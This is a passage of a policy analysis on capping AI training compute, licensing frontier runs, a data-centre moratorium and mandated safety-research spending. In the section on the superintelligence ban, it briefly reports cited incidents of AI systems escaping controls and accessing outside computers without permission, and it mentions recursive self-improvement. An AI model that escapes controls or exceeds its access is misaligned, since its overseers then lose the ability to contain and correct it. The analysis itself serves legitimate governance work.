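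California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to restricting development because it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not include that requirement.

### A cap on each training run

A per-run cap forbids anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill works this way, with a limit of 10^25 operations per run. A per-run cap is the simplest kind of ceiling, and it targets the models likely to be the most capable. But a developer can still do as many smaller runs as it can afford.

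Smaller training runs can produce very good models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recall in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that many people expected OpenAI's next major model in 2024 to use far more training compute than GPT-4. OpenAI instead released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Reasoning models also improve when they have longer to think about a question. That computing happens after training, so a per-run cap on training compute does not cover it.

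The cap also needs a rule about where a run begins and ends. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and they restart failed runs from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computing in either case should count. The EU AI Act's recitals include the computing used to produce synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. A developer that guesses wrong under a threshold may face unexpected paperwork, but if a ceiling is backed by prison sentences, the developer needs the answer before it starts. The statute or a regulation therefore has to define which computing counts.

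The Sanders–Casar pause also covers fine-tuning, so a company could not evade it by improving a large model it had already trained. But the pause could also stop the company from retraining the model to remove a dangerous flaw. Drafters should allow such repairs, perhaps only if the company reports them and tests whether the model has gained other abilities.

### A cap on operations over a period

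A limit on total operations caps the computation a company or research group can use across all its work. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month. The allowance could renew each month, or only after an audit confirmed that the developer was doing nothing prohibited. A developer could not get around the limit by splitting one training run into ten, and the computation it used for experiments and for generating synthetic training data would count automatically.

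Serving customers would also use up a developer's computing allowance. Suppose a company is allowed 10^26 FLOP a year and offers a chatbot with 200 billion parameters. Each token of text takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP, so the allowance covers 2.5 × 10^14 tokens. Even if the company trained nothing, 100 million users would use up the allowance at about 6,800 tokens each per day, roughly one long conversation.

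If a legislature set the allowance high enough to cover serving customers, a company could turn some of them away for a few months and use their share for one enormous training run. Exempting the computing used to serve customers would be better, but officials would then have to distinguish a model that is answering customers from one that is producing training data or doing research for its developer, and the calculations on the chips look much the same.

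### A cap on hardware

A hardware cap bars a company from holding more than a set amount of computing capacity, regardless of how the company uses it. Barnett gives the example of a cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would allow five Nvidia H100 chips (the generation after the A100) or 16 A100s. The law would have to cover chips that a company uses as well as chips it owns, because developers would otherwise rent chips to avoid the cap.

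Chips are easier to track than calculations, because a government can register each one and check where it is. But a hardware cap restricts harmless work as much as dangerous work. A hospital group or drug company with a large cluster would need an exemption even if it never trained a general model. A hardware cap alone also limits only how fast a company can compute, not the size of its largest run, because the company can run the same machines for longer.

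### A licence above a set amount

A licensing law forbids training above a set amount of computing power without permission. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects governments to introduce licensing in stages. Developers would at first have to notify the government of a planned training run, later to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to wait for approval. The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those prepared by nuclear power station operators. Regulators already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments in advance.

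Belfield would enforce this partly through the supply of chips. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to gather the thousands of advanced chips a frontier training run needs. This would hurt the company more than a fine, which it could treat as a cost of doing business.

A licence is more flexible than a flat cap because the regulator can approve a large run that appears safe. But the regulator has to decide before the model exists, when there is the least evidence about it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine during training, and developers would have to apply even earlier. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A strict regulator could refuse every application if developers had to prove that an unbuilt model was safe, but hardly any if the regulator had to prove that it was dangerous.

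Approval can also come later, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, which after the pause would require federal approval before a company deployed an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials can test the model at that stage, but it already exists, so someone could steal it or its developer could use it internally.

### The proposed numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through international agreements. Four of them, all published in 2025, set a maximum size for a training run. Scher et al. would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and Al Ramiah et al. at 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would both set it at 10^27. A legislature could write any of these limits into a domestic statute.

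To see what they mean in practice, take 100,000 modern chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is about 40% of an H100's top speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

| Proposal | Largest legal run | Time on 100,000 chips | Where licensing or monitoring begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s (monitoring) |
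| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | No figure |
| Sanders–Casar bill, during the pause | 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | Does not apply |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figures, or just under six days on these chips. The first three ceilings in the table would have made that training run illegal, while the other two would allow one 50 times larger.

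All four proposals are meant to prevent a catastrophe, yet their numbers differ by a factor of a thousand. This is partly because they reflect different views of how much risk to accept, and partly because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to make a model dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no evidence in the research literature that models above 10^26 FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. A legislator who picks one of these numbers is judging how cautious to be, and should say so instead of presenting the number as a scientific result.

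A lower ceiling is also harder to enforce. Breaking the 10^24 limit in 90 days would take about 320 chips, compared with about 320,000 for the 10^27 limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 chips.

Two of the proposals limit computing speed as well as the size of training runs. Miotti and colleagues would forbid more than 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 10,000 H100s at top speed, and Aguirre would forbid more than 10^20. If the limit applied to the whole cluster used for training, a developer under the Miotti rules would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP at 40% efficiency, so the speed limit would restrict developers long before they reached the 10^27 ceiling.

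### Whether a cap slows research

A ceiling leaves developers free to find methods that need less compute. Barnett estimates that developers can currently reach the same level of capability with about a third of the compute a year later. But researchers need compute to discover these methods, so a strict enough ceiling might also slow their discovery.

To find out how strict a ceiling would need to be, Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers used in the main training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models on which those two were based. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

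Many important ideas took little computing power to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That is 1/25,000 of the strictest ceiling in the table. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only brief tests. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second, or about 50 H100s.

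Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under each kind of cap. Limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, and so would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The loss of half of all innovations applies to a ceiling at the level of GPT-2, which took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The strictest ceiling in the table is about 500 times higher and the loosest about 500,000 times higher, so nearly all the listed research could have gone ahead under any of them. The count also treats every innovation as equally valuable, although the transformer has surely mattered more than most of the others, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

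Other weaknesses of the study could bias its estimates in either direction. Each innovation probably took more compute than the study counted, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and later researchers often used far more compute to confirm that an idea worked at scale. But these researchers had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models. The study also omits innovations that companies kept secret and methods for training after the main run, where much recent progress has occurred.

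Research is requiring more compute, which could make caps more effective later. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then start to restrict a good deal of research, provided it applied to a project's total compute and not to each run.

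Even if a ceiling did not affect research, it would slow AI progress. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year and efficiency improves threefold, which together amount to a 12-fold yearly increase in effective compute. If a ceiling froze the size of runs, only the efficiency gain would remain, and effective compute would double 1.6 times a year instead of 3.6, a little under half the previous pace. A ceiling might therefore roughly double the time available to prepare for a given level of capability. That extra time would be very valuable, but the ceiling would not prevent developers from reaching that level. Barnett, who favours giving up some speed for safety, thinks caps need to be combined with other legal measures.

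### When the number goes out of date

A ceiling meant to hold capability steady would have to fall as training methods improved. If the methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would need to drop to about 1.2 × 10^23 after four years. Forty chips could reach that limit in three months, so a law written for a few very large companies would by then also apply to university departments.

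Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it if training became more efficient. They might raise it if they learned that models of a given size were harmless, if society became better at defending itself, or if cheaper chips brought more small companies within the law. The last reason is weaker for a ceiling, because a model that was too dangerous to train for $100 million is no safer when it costs $10 million, and more people can afford to train it.

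The law can adjust the ceiling by formula or leave changes to an official. One formula that Heim and Koessler discuss ties the threshold to the largest model trained so far. This would work badly for a ceiling, because nobody could lawfully train a larger model and the ceiling would stay as fixed as one written in the statute. A formula that cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year would avoid that problem, but it would assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, which is not guaranteed.

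Existing rules therefore rely on officials to update their figures. The Biden order told the Secretary of Commerce to do so regularly, and Heim and Koessler recommended a review at least every couple of months. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its figure unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Congress cannot copy that arrangement exactly, because it can overturn an agency's decision only by passing another law.

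If an official had full control of the ceiling, a president who opposed it could appoint someone to raise it so high that it restricted nobody, without asking Congress to repeal anything. If only Congress could change the ceiling, it might stay the same for a decade. A sensible compromise would let the agency lower the ceiling after publishing its evidence, but require a vote of Congress to raise it more than, say, twofold. Developers would also need protection for runs already under way, since they can't plan a six-month run under a limit that may fall in the third month.

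### Regulating by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, which avoids the need for compute figures. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute instead of research and development spending.

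A law triggered by a company's spending handles o1-mini well, because it covers a company that spends billions whether its best model is large or small, and whether the model's abilities come from training or from long reasoning. The law can also address risks that have little to do with any one model, such as a developer failing to protect a secret training method from foreign spies or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems. Start-ups stay outside the law until they spend heavily. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would not have to revise the trigger as often.

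A spending limit has drawbacks. A skilled team could build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion, especially as methods improve. By Barnett's figures, the compute a dollar buys also rises by about 30% a year, so after five years $1 billion would buy nearly four times as much. Companies could divide their spending among affiliates unless the law counted it together. The sample text also defines the research it covers partly by comparing models with "typical human cognition", which is no easier to measure than training compute.

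Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending figure that would trigger duties. It would not replace a ceiling, because a law that forbids something must still say what is forbidden. A legislature could combine the two by requiring companies above the spending figure to obtain licences for their largest runs. It should not make the figure a maximum, because safety research would count towards a cap on research spending, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to cut that research.

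### The case for and against a ban on superintelligence

Few bills would cap developers' computing power. Congress was debating AI regulation in September 2026 with no vote expected soon, as St. George reports in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026). CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed while milder ones had become law. The Michigan and Massachusetts bills still under discussion in June followed the milder pattern of safety frameworks and disclosure.

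The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level of cognitive performance.

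Sanders's office cites recent incidents in which systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controls or accessed outside computers without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. If companies cannot contain the models they have, it is reasonable to doubt they could contain much more capable ones. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The possibility of self-improvement is the best argument for acting before a model is trained, because a finished model may have already helped build the next one by the time a regulator acts.

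Some employees of AI companies also support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could "either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Their support is notable because they know the technology and may lose money if the bill passes, though it does not show what most of their colleagues think.

President Trump opposes any such limit. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly in September. The stronger objections are to the bill's design. Its first definition does not specify whether a system must match an average person or an expert, or how many kinds of task count as a broad range. On a loose reading, some models already on sale might qualify. The 10^25 limit is much clearer, but once it ended, the law would depend on the vaguer definition unless the new department wrote its own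 measurable rules.

A pause can also lead to a jump in capabilities when it ends. If developers kept buying chips for two years while the law capped their training runs, they could use all those chips as soon as the cap was lifted, along with two years of better methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, that improvement alone would have the same effect as nine times the compute. Defenders of a pause can reply that researchers would also have had two more years to work on safety, if that work was funded.

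### A moratorium on new data centres

Stopping the construction of data centres would prevent some of that build-up. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which is S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House, according to Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress*. The bill would forbid companies, whether or not they develop AI, from starting or upgrading AI data centre projects. Existing centres could keep working.

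The moratorium would last until Congress passed AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", as quoted in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. That legislation would have to lift the moratorium explicitly and deal with electricity bills, the environment, jobs lost to automation, union labour on construction sites and federal oversight of AI. This gives the industry a strong reason to want a comprehensive law. But 41 senators could block that law by filibuster and keep the moratorium in place indefinitely, even if most of Congress wanted to end it.

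The moratorium is an indirect limit on dangerous models because so many chips are already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A developer with a twentieth of them could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. Companies could also shift computing power from serving customers to training, or build data centres abroad. Companies that already had large data centres would gain an advantage over newcomers, who could not build their own or easily rent space without new supply.

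Most of the bill's support comes from people worried about the data centres themselves. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Residents can face higher bills, pollution and pressure on water supplies, while the profits go elsewhere. A pause would let governments settle who pays for new power lines before companies build, while they still need permission and are easier to bargain with.

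Opponents warn of losing to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag". This objection is more serious against a moratorium than against a cap on the largest training runs, because a moratorium also restricts the computing that hospitals, businesses and scientists use to run ordinary models. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, adds that American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs and $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. Those figures cover all data centres, but the bill would leave existing ones open, so the jobs at risk are those in future construction and operation.

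A narrower law could address complaints about electricity bills without limiting compute. In mid-September the House was preparing a bipartisan vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to protect residents from data centre costs. Trump has also asked technology companies to commit to generating their own power. Neither measure would address worries about what the models might do, and companies that paid for their own power stations might expand faster.

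The moratorium's prospects improved with the November elections. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor. Food & Water Watch says that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a national moratorium. In March, however, most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill in January, it could still be filibustered in the Senate, and the president wants more data centres.

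## Requiring developers to pay for safety work

A pause or a ceiling gives safety researchers time but no money. A legislature could require developers to fund safety work through a safety floor or a levy, or use a tax credit to encourage them to fund it.

### The call for one third

The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024. The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

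The fraction is a judgment about the stakes, not a calculation. The paper is a call to companies and funders rather than a draft law, so it does not say who would audit the spending or what would happen to a company that fell short. The money would pay for a broad range of work, including making models honest and robust, understanding how they reach their answers, testing them for dangerous abilities, building defences against misuse, and reducing bias.

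Later proposals come closer to legislation. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a legal minimum share of each developer's compute for safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. In October the California state senator Josh Becker announced a Frontier AI Safety Act. The bill would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), which gave no figure for the percentage. California's legislature had finished its regular work for the year by then, so the bill probably cannot be formally introduced until the new session opens on 7 December.

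No American or European law in force appears to require AI developers to devote a set share of their resources to safety work. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to controls and outside auditors but sets aside no compute for safety research. Gan also reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, which is based on one week of best-effort labelling. If that share is typical, requiring developers to use at least a third of their research compute for safety would increase safety compute more than fivefold.

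### One developer under three rules

The table shows a hypothetical developer that spends 5% of its $10 billion research budget, or $500 million, on safety. It excludes ordinary tax deductions and any other changes the developer might make to its plans.

| Rule | Effect on the developer | Money for safety work | Cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third floor | Moves $2.83 billion from other research | $3.33 billion | None |
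| 1% levy on the research budget | Pays $100 million | $500 million in the company, up to $100 million outside it | None |
| 20% credit on all safety spending | Receives $100 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| 20% credit on increases only | No change | $500 million | None |

The floor looks far more powerful than the levy because of the rates used here, but a legislature could choose others. A levy would have to be about 28% to raise as much as the floor adds. The credit in the third row is the worst value as it stands, because the Treasury pays $100 million for work the developer was doing anyway.

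The developer could meet the floor in other ways. To keep its $9.5 billion of other research, it would have to raise its total budget to $14.25 billion and spend $4.75 billion of that on safety. Or it could keep safety spending at $500 million and cut everything else to $1 billion, which would comply without any new safety work. That is unlikely at a company racing its rivals, but it shows that a percentage floor sets only safety's minimum share of the budget. A legislature that wants a certain amount of safety research should also set a minimum in dollars or FLOP.

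A developer at the one-third floor must spend another $1 on safety for every extra $2 it spends on making models more capable. If it sees no value in the safety work, the floor amounts to a 50% surcharge on capability research. The rule therefore both funds safety work and discourages capability research, and a legislator may want only one of these effects.

### A floor spent inside the company

Under a spending floor, the developer chooses which safety work to fund. Its researchers can experiment on models that nobody outside the company has seen, they know where those models fail, and they can put a finding into the next model within weeks. But the developer also decides which questions to leave alone, and it has little reason to pay for research that might show that its main product is unsafe to sell.

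The developer also sees the results first, and may be the only one who does unless the law requires publication. A rival could then spend millions repeating the same experiment. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the work was about safety.

A developer has two simple ways to reduce the cost of meeting the floor. It can count more of its existing work as safety, which is a problem of definition and measurement. It can also shrink the budget from which the law calculates the share. If the developer in the example reclassified $3 billion of its other research as product engineering, its research budget would fall to $7 billion and its required safety spending would fall by $1 billion, to $2.33 billion, with no change in the work itself. Basing the floor on total compute would prevent this, because moving chips between departments doesn't change the total.

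To discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether a company has published the results of all work done on the reserved compute, and nearly all the code. Auditors would not have to distinguish the two kinds of research, which the project thinks a regulator would struggle to do. A company could still use the reserved compute to improve its models, but it would have much less reason to, because it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

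Companies would keep their most valuable methods out of experiments they had to publish, and safety research on an outdated system is less useful. The proposal therefore allows approved exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design, and lets researchers appeal to the auditors for more. The required share would start at 5% because the public could tolerate the loss if companies wasted it or spent it all on capabilities. It would rise only once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety than capability. Publication would also need a security exception, which the project's outline doesn't discuss at length, because a paper on how to strip a model's safeguards can serve as instructions.

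Companies could instead donate the required share to outside safety charities. People with less to lose from unfavorable findings would then choose the work, although a developer that could pick the charity would still have some influence over them. Another option in the same proposal would let companies keep the work private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company gained from any capability insights, and the government would adjust the floor accordingly. This would require far more judgment from auditors than checking whether a company has published its work.

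### What health insurers did under a floor

American health insurers have had a spending floor since 2011. The Affordable Care Act requires them to spend at least 80% of premiums from individual and small-employer plans, and 85% from large-employer plans, on medical care and improving its quality. The share spent this way is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that collects $1 billion in premiums from individual plans, after certain taxes and fees, and spends $750 million on care must return the $50 million shortfall to its customers. The first rebates, in 2012, came to about $1.1 billion. The test now uses a three-year average, so that one unusually healthy year doesn't put an insurer in breach.

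The rule is straightforward to apply because it sets a required percentage, insurers report their spending against it, and the consequence of falling short is calculated by subtraction. But it gives insurers that can pass costs on to customers less reason to bargain with hospitals. An insurer at the 80% limit can keep at most 20% of premiums for administration and profit. If its medical costs are $800 million, it can charge $1 billion and keep $200 million. If costs rise to $900 million, it can charge $1.125 billion and keep $225 million.

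*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) used the introduction of the rule as a natural experiment and found that insurers' medical costs rose almost one for one with their shortfall from the new minimum. Costs rose by about 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, while premiums did not change. Insurers had closed the gap by spending more on claims instead of charging less, the opposite of what Congress mainly wanted.

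That result is partly encouraging for AI. A legislature that imposes a safety floor wants spending to rise, and the insurers' behaviour suggests that a clear minimum can move large sums. But higher medical costs can reflect higher prices rather than more care, and a developer could likewise pay more for the same safety work, such as by renting chips from its own cloud division at an inflated price. Safety research would also be harder to police than medicine, because patients may complain about poor treatment, but nobody is waiting for the results of a company's badly designed safety experiment.

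The rebate is worth copying. A developer that missed its floor could pay the shortfall into a public research fund, so it would gain nothing by underspending. In the example, the developer that stayed at 5% would owe $2.83 billion. Developers could do the work themselves or pay someone else to do it, so a company with no good ideas for safety research wouldn't have to run its own projects.

### Whose compute pays

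A safety floor set as a share of the research budget takes compute mostly from capability research, unless the company enlarges that budget. If the floor is a share of all compute, the company can instead take compute from its customers by serving fewer of them or slowing their service. The AI Futures Project would prevent that by also requiring companies to use about 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. With 25% for safety, only about 5% would be left for capability research, so the final version of its proposal is far stricter than a one-third floor.

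Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled the choice. In his scenario, a developer starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A regulator wants to reduce the risk of permanently losing control of AI in that period, but will accept only a limited loss of service to customers. Gan compares how much risk each source of safety compute removes per unit of service lost.

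Taking compute for safety work from customers immediately reduces their service. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs each dangerous stage and delays better models. Capability research then finishes later, so its chips become free later. If customers could use those chips at once, this delay is a large loss, and the compute for safety work should come from customers. If most of the chips would sit idle, some of the compute should come from capability research too. In Gan's baseline, the answer changes when customers would end up with about 63.5% of all compute.

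The answer also depends on how much of its compute the developer already uses for capability research. When that share is above about 64%, a small cut delays progress so little that research is always the cheaper source of compute. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as evidence that the company is above this threshold, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

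His result on when to do safety work conflicts with the cautious start that the AI Futures Project recommends. Knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, so early safety work is worth more. In the scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. The best constant safety share, 14.8% of compute, reduces it to about 58%. Spending 25.8% on safety until the developer is 30% of the way through, and 5% after that, reduces it to about 52% at the same cost to customers.

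Gan assumed the risks instead of measuring them, so these percentages are not predictions. The argument for spending early doesn't depend on their exact size, but it does require the early money to produce real safety knowledge. A government that doesn't yet know how to recognise safety research therefore has a good reason to start small. Gan's tests suggest that it should first find out whether safety work also advances capability. Uncertainty about this mattered much more than uncertainty about how productive safety research is, which made little difference to his best rule.

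### A levy and the vote to spend it

A public body can use a levy to fund research that no developer would fund, such as comparisons of rival companies' models, and publish the results. A levy also raises money from companies that do no safety research. Since outside researchers often can't examine the most advanced models, a law that creates a research levy should also require developers to give them access.

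A developer can reduce its levy by shrinking whatever the law taxes, just as it can shrink the budget used to calculate a spending floor. It can also cut its own safety spending. If the example developer paid its $100 million and then dropped $100 million of safety work on the grounds that the government was now doing it, total safety spending would return to $500 million.

The money developers pay may also never reach researchers. Companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs since 1992, and the fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Congress has to renew the authority for these fees every five years, and it next expires in September 2027. The FDA can collect and spend the fees only to the extent that each year's appropriations act allows. The law also requires the agency to spend a minimum amount of ordinary public money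 on drug review, which stops Congress from simply replacing that money with fees.

This usually works well, because companies want their drugs reviewed and press Congress to maintain the funding. But during the funding lapse of autumn 2025, the FDA could continue reviews with fees it already held but could not accept new applications that required a fee. AI developers would have less reason to lobby for a safety levy, because they gain nothing from having money spent promptly on research that might embarrass them, unless a licence or approval depends on it.

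The Nuclear Waste Fund shows how badly a levy can go. A 1982 law made the owners of nuclear power stations pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, and the government promised to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. It still hasn't built a place to put the fuel. The fees came in automatically and made the federal deficit look smaller, but spending them required an appropriation that had to compete with other programmes. Congress stopped funding the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada after 2010, but the companies, and through them their customers, went on paying about $750 million a year.

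In 2013 a federal appeals court told the Energy Department to propose a fee of zero, because the department could not justify charging for a disposal programme it no longer had. Collection stopped in 2014. The fund still holds more than $40 billion, and taxpayers have separately paid the power companies billions in damages for the government's failure to take the waste.

A legislature can avoid this by making the levy's proceeds mandatory spending, which doesn't require an annual vote. Congress funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that way, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024.

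### Charges on developers and platforms

New York will soon have a narrow levy on AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies it as S. 8828. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

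That bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the department to charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. It defines these developers by the same compute and revenue tests as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share.

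Developers will pay for the office that supervises them, but not for safety research. The act doesn't define "pro rata", so the department will have to choose how to divide the cost. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies qualified, each would pay $1 million under an equal division. Under a division by revenue, a company that earned half the group's total would pay $3 million. The legislature still has to vote on the office's budget, because New York's constitution allows payments from state funds only under an appropriation.

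The European Union has learned that the method of calculating a fee matters. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the European Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Each service's share depends mainly on its number of monthly users. The Commission calculated the 2023 fees using estimates from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, according to the EU General Court's judgment in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025).

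Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set them. It held that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it in a delegated act rather than attaching it to decisions on individual companies. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The court did not object to the charge itself. It kept the fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so the Commission could correct the procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025).

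The Commission continued to charge supervisory fees. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat under Digital Services Act* (2026) records a challenge to a fee set on 26 November 2025, less than three months after the ruling. Meta, Google, Amazon and TikTok had also brought new cases by March 2026, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). Their objections include the use of profits from a whole corporate group.

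The Digital Services Act caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. A similar cap would be a mistake in an AI levy. A developer can spend billions on research and still make a loss, so it might owe nothing while posing as much risk as a profitable rival. Research spending or compute would be a better base. The Act does set a good example in accountability, since it requires the European Commission to publish an annual report to the European Parliament and the Council on the fees.

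### When dearer computing makes AI safer

Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would raise money, but it would also change how developers use the chips they can still afford, which might help or harm safety.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this second effect with a mathematical model. In the model, developers compete to build a powerful and possibly dangerous technology. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. The model shows how this division changes with the price of computing power.

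If all developers are alike, making compute more expensive promotes safety if and only if performance scales faster with resources than safety does. As a simplified example, suppose a tax halves the compute that developers put into performance and into safety. If doubling the compute for each raises performance by 74% but safety by only 32%, halving it cuts performance to 57% of its former level and safety to 76%. The models are then weaker, but safer relative to their power. If the two rates were swapped, the tax would do harm, because safety would fall further than performance.

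Nobody has measured these rates well enough for a legislature to know which case it faces. Training larger models has reliably raised performance, which gives some reason to expect the favourable case, but safety methods that use models to check other models may also scale well. The result also covers only the effect of the price. A government that spent the proceeds on good safety research could do more good than harm overall, even if the price effect was harmful.

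In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes. Subsidizing the more productive developer is often better than subsidizing its rivals. Subsidizing the developer most worried about safety works if it is much more worried than the others, but often makes everyone less safe if it is only somewhat more worried. This undermines the popular idea of giving cheap public computing to whichever company seems the most responsible. However, real developers differ in ways that a simple contest leaves out, and they may care about their reputations or the law as well as winning.

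### A credit for those who want it

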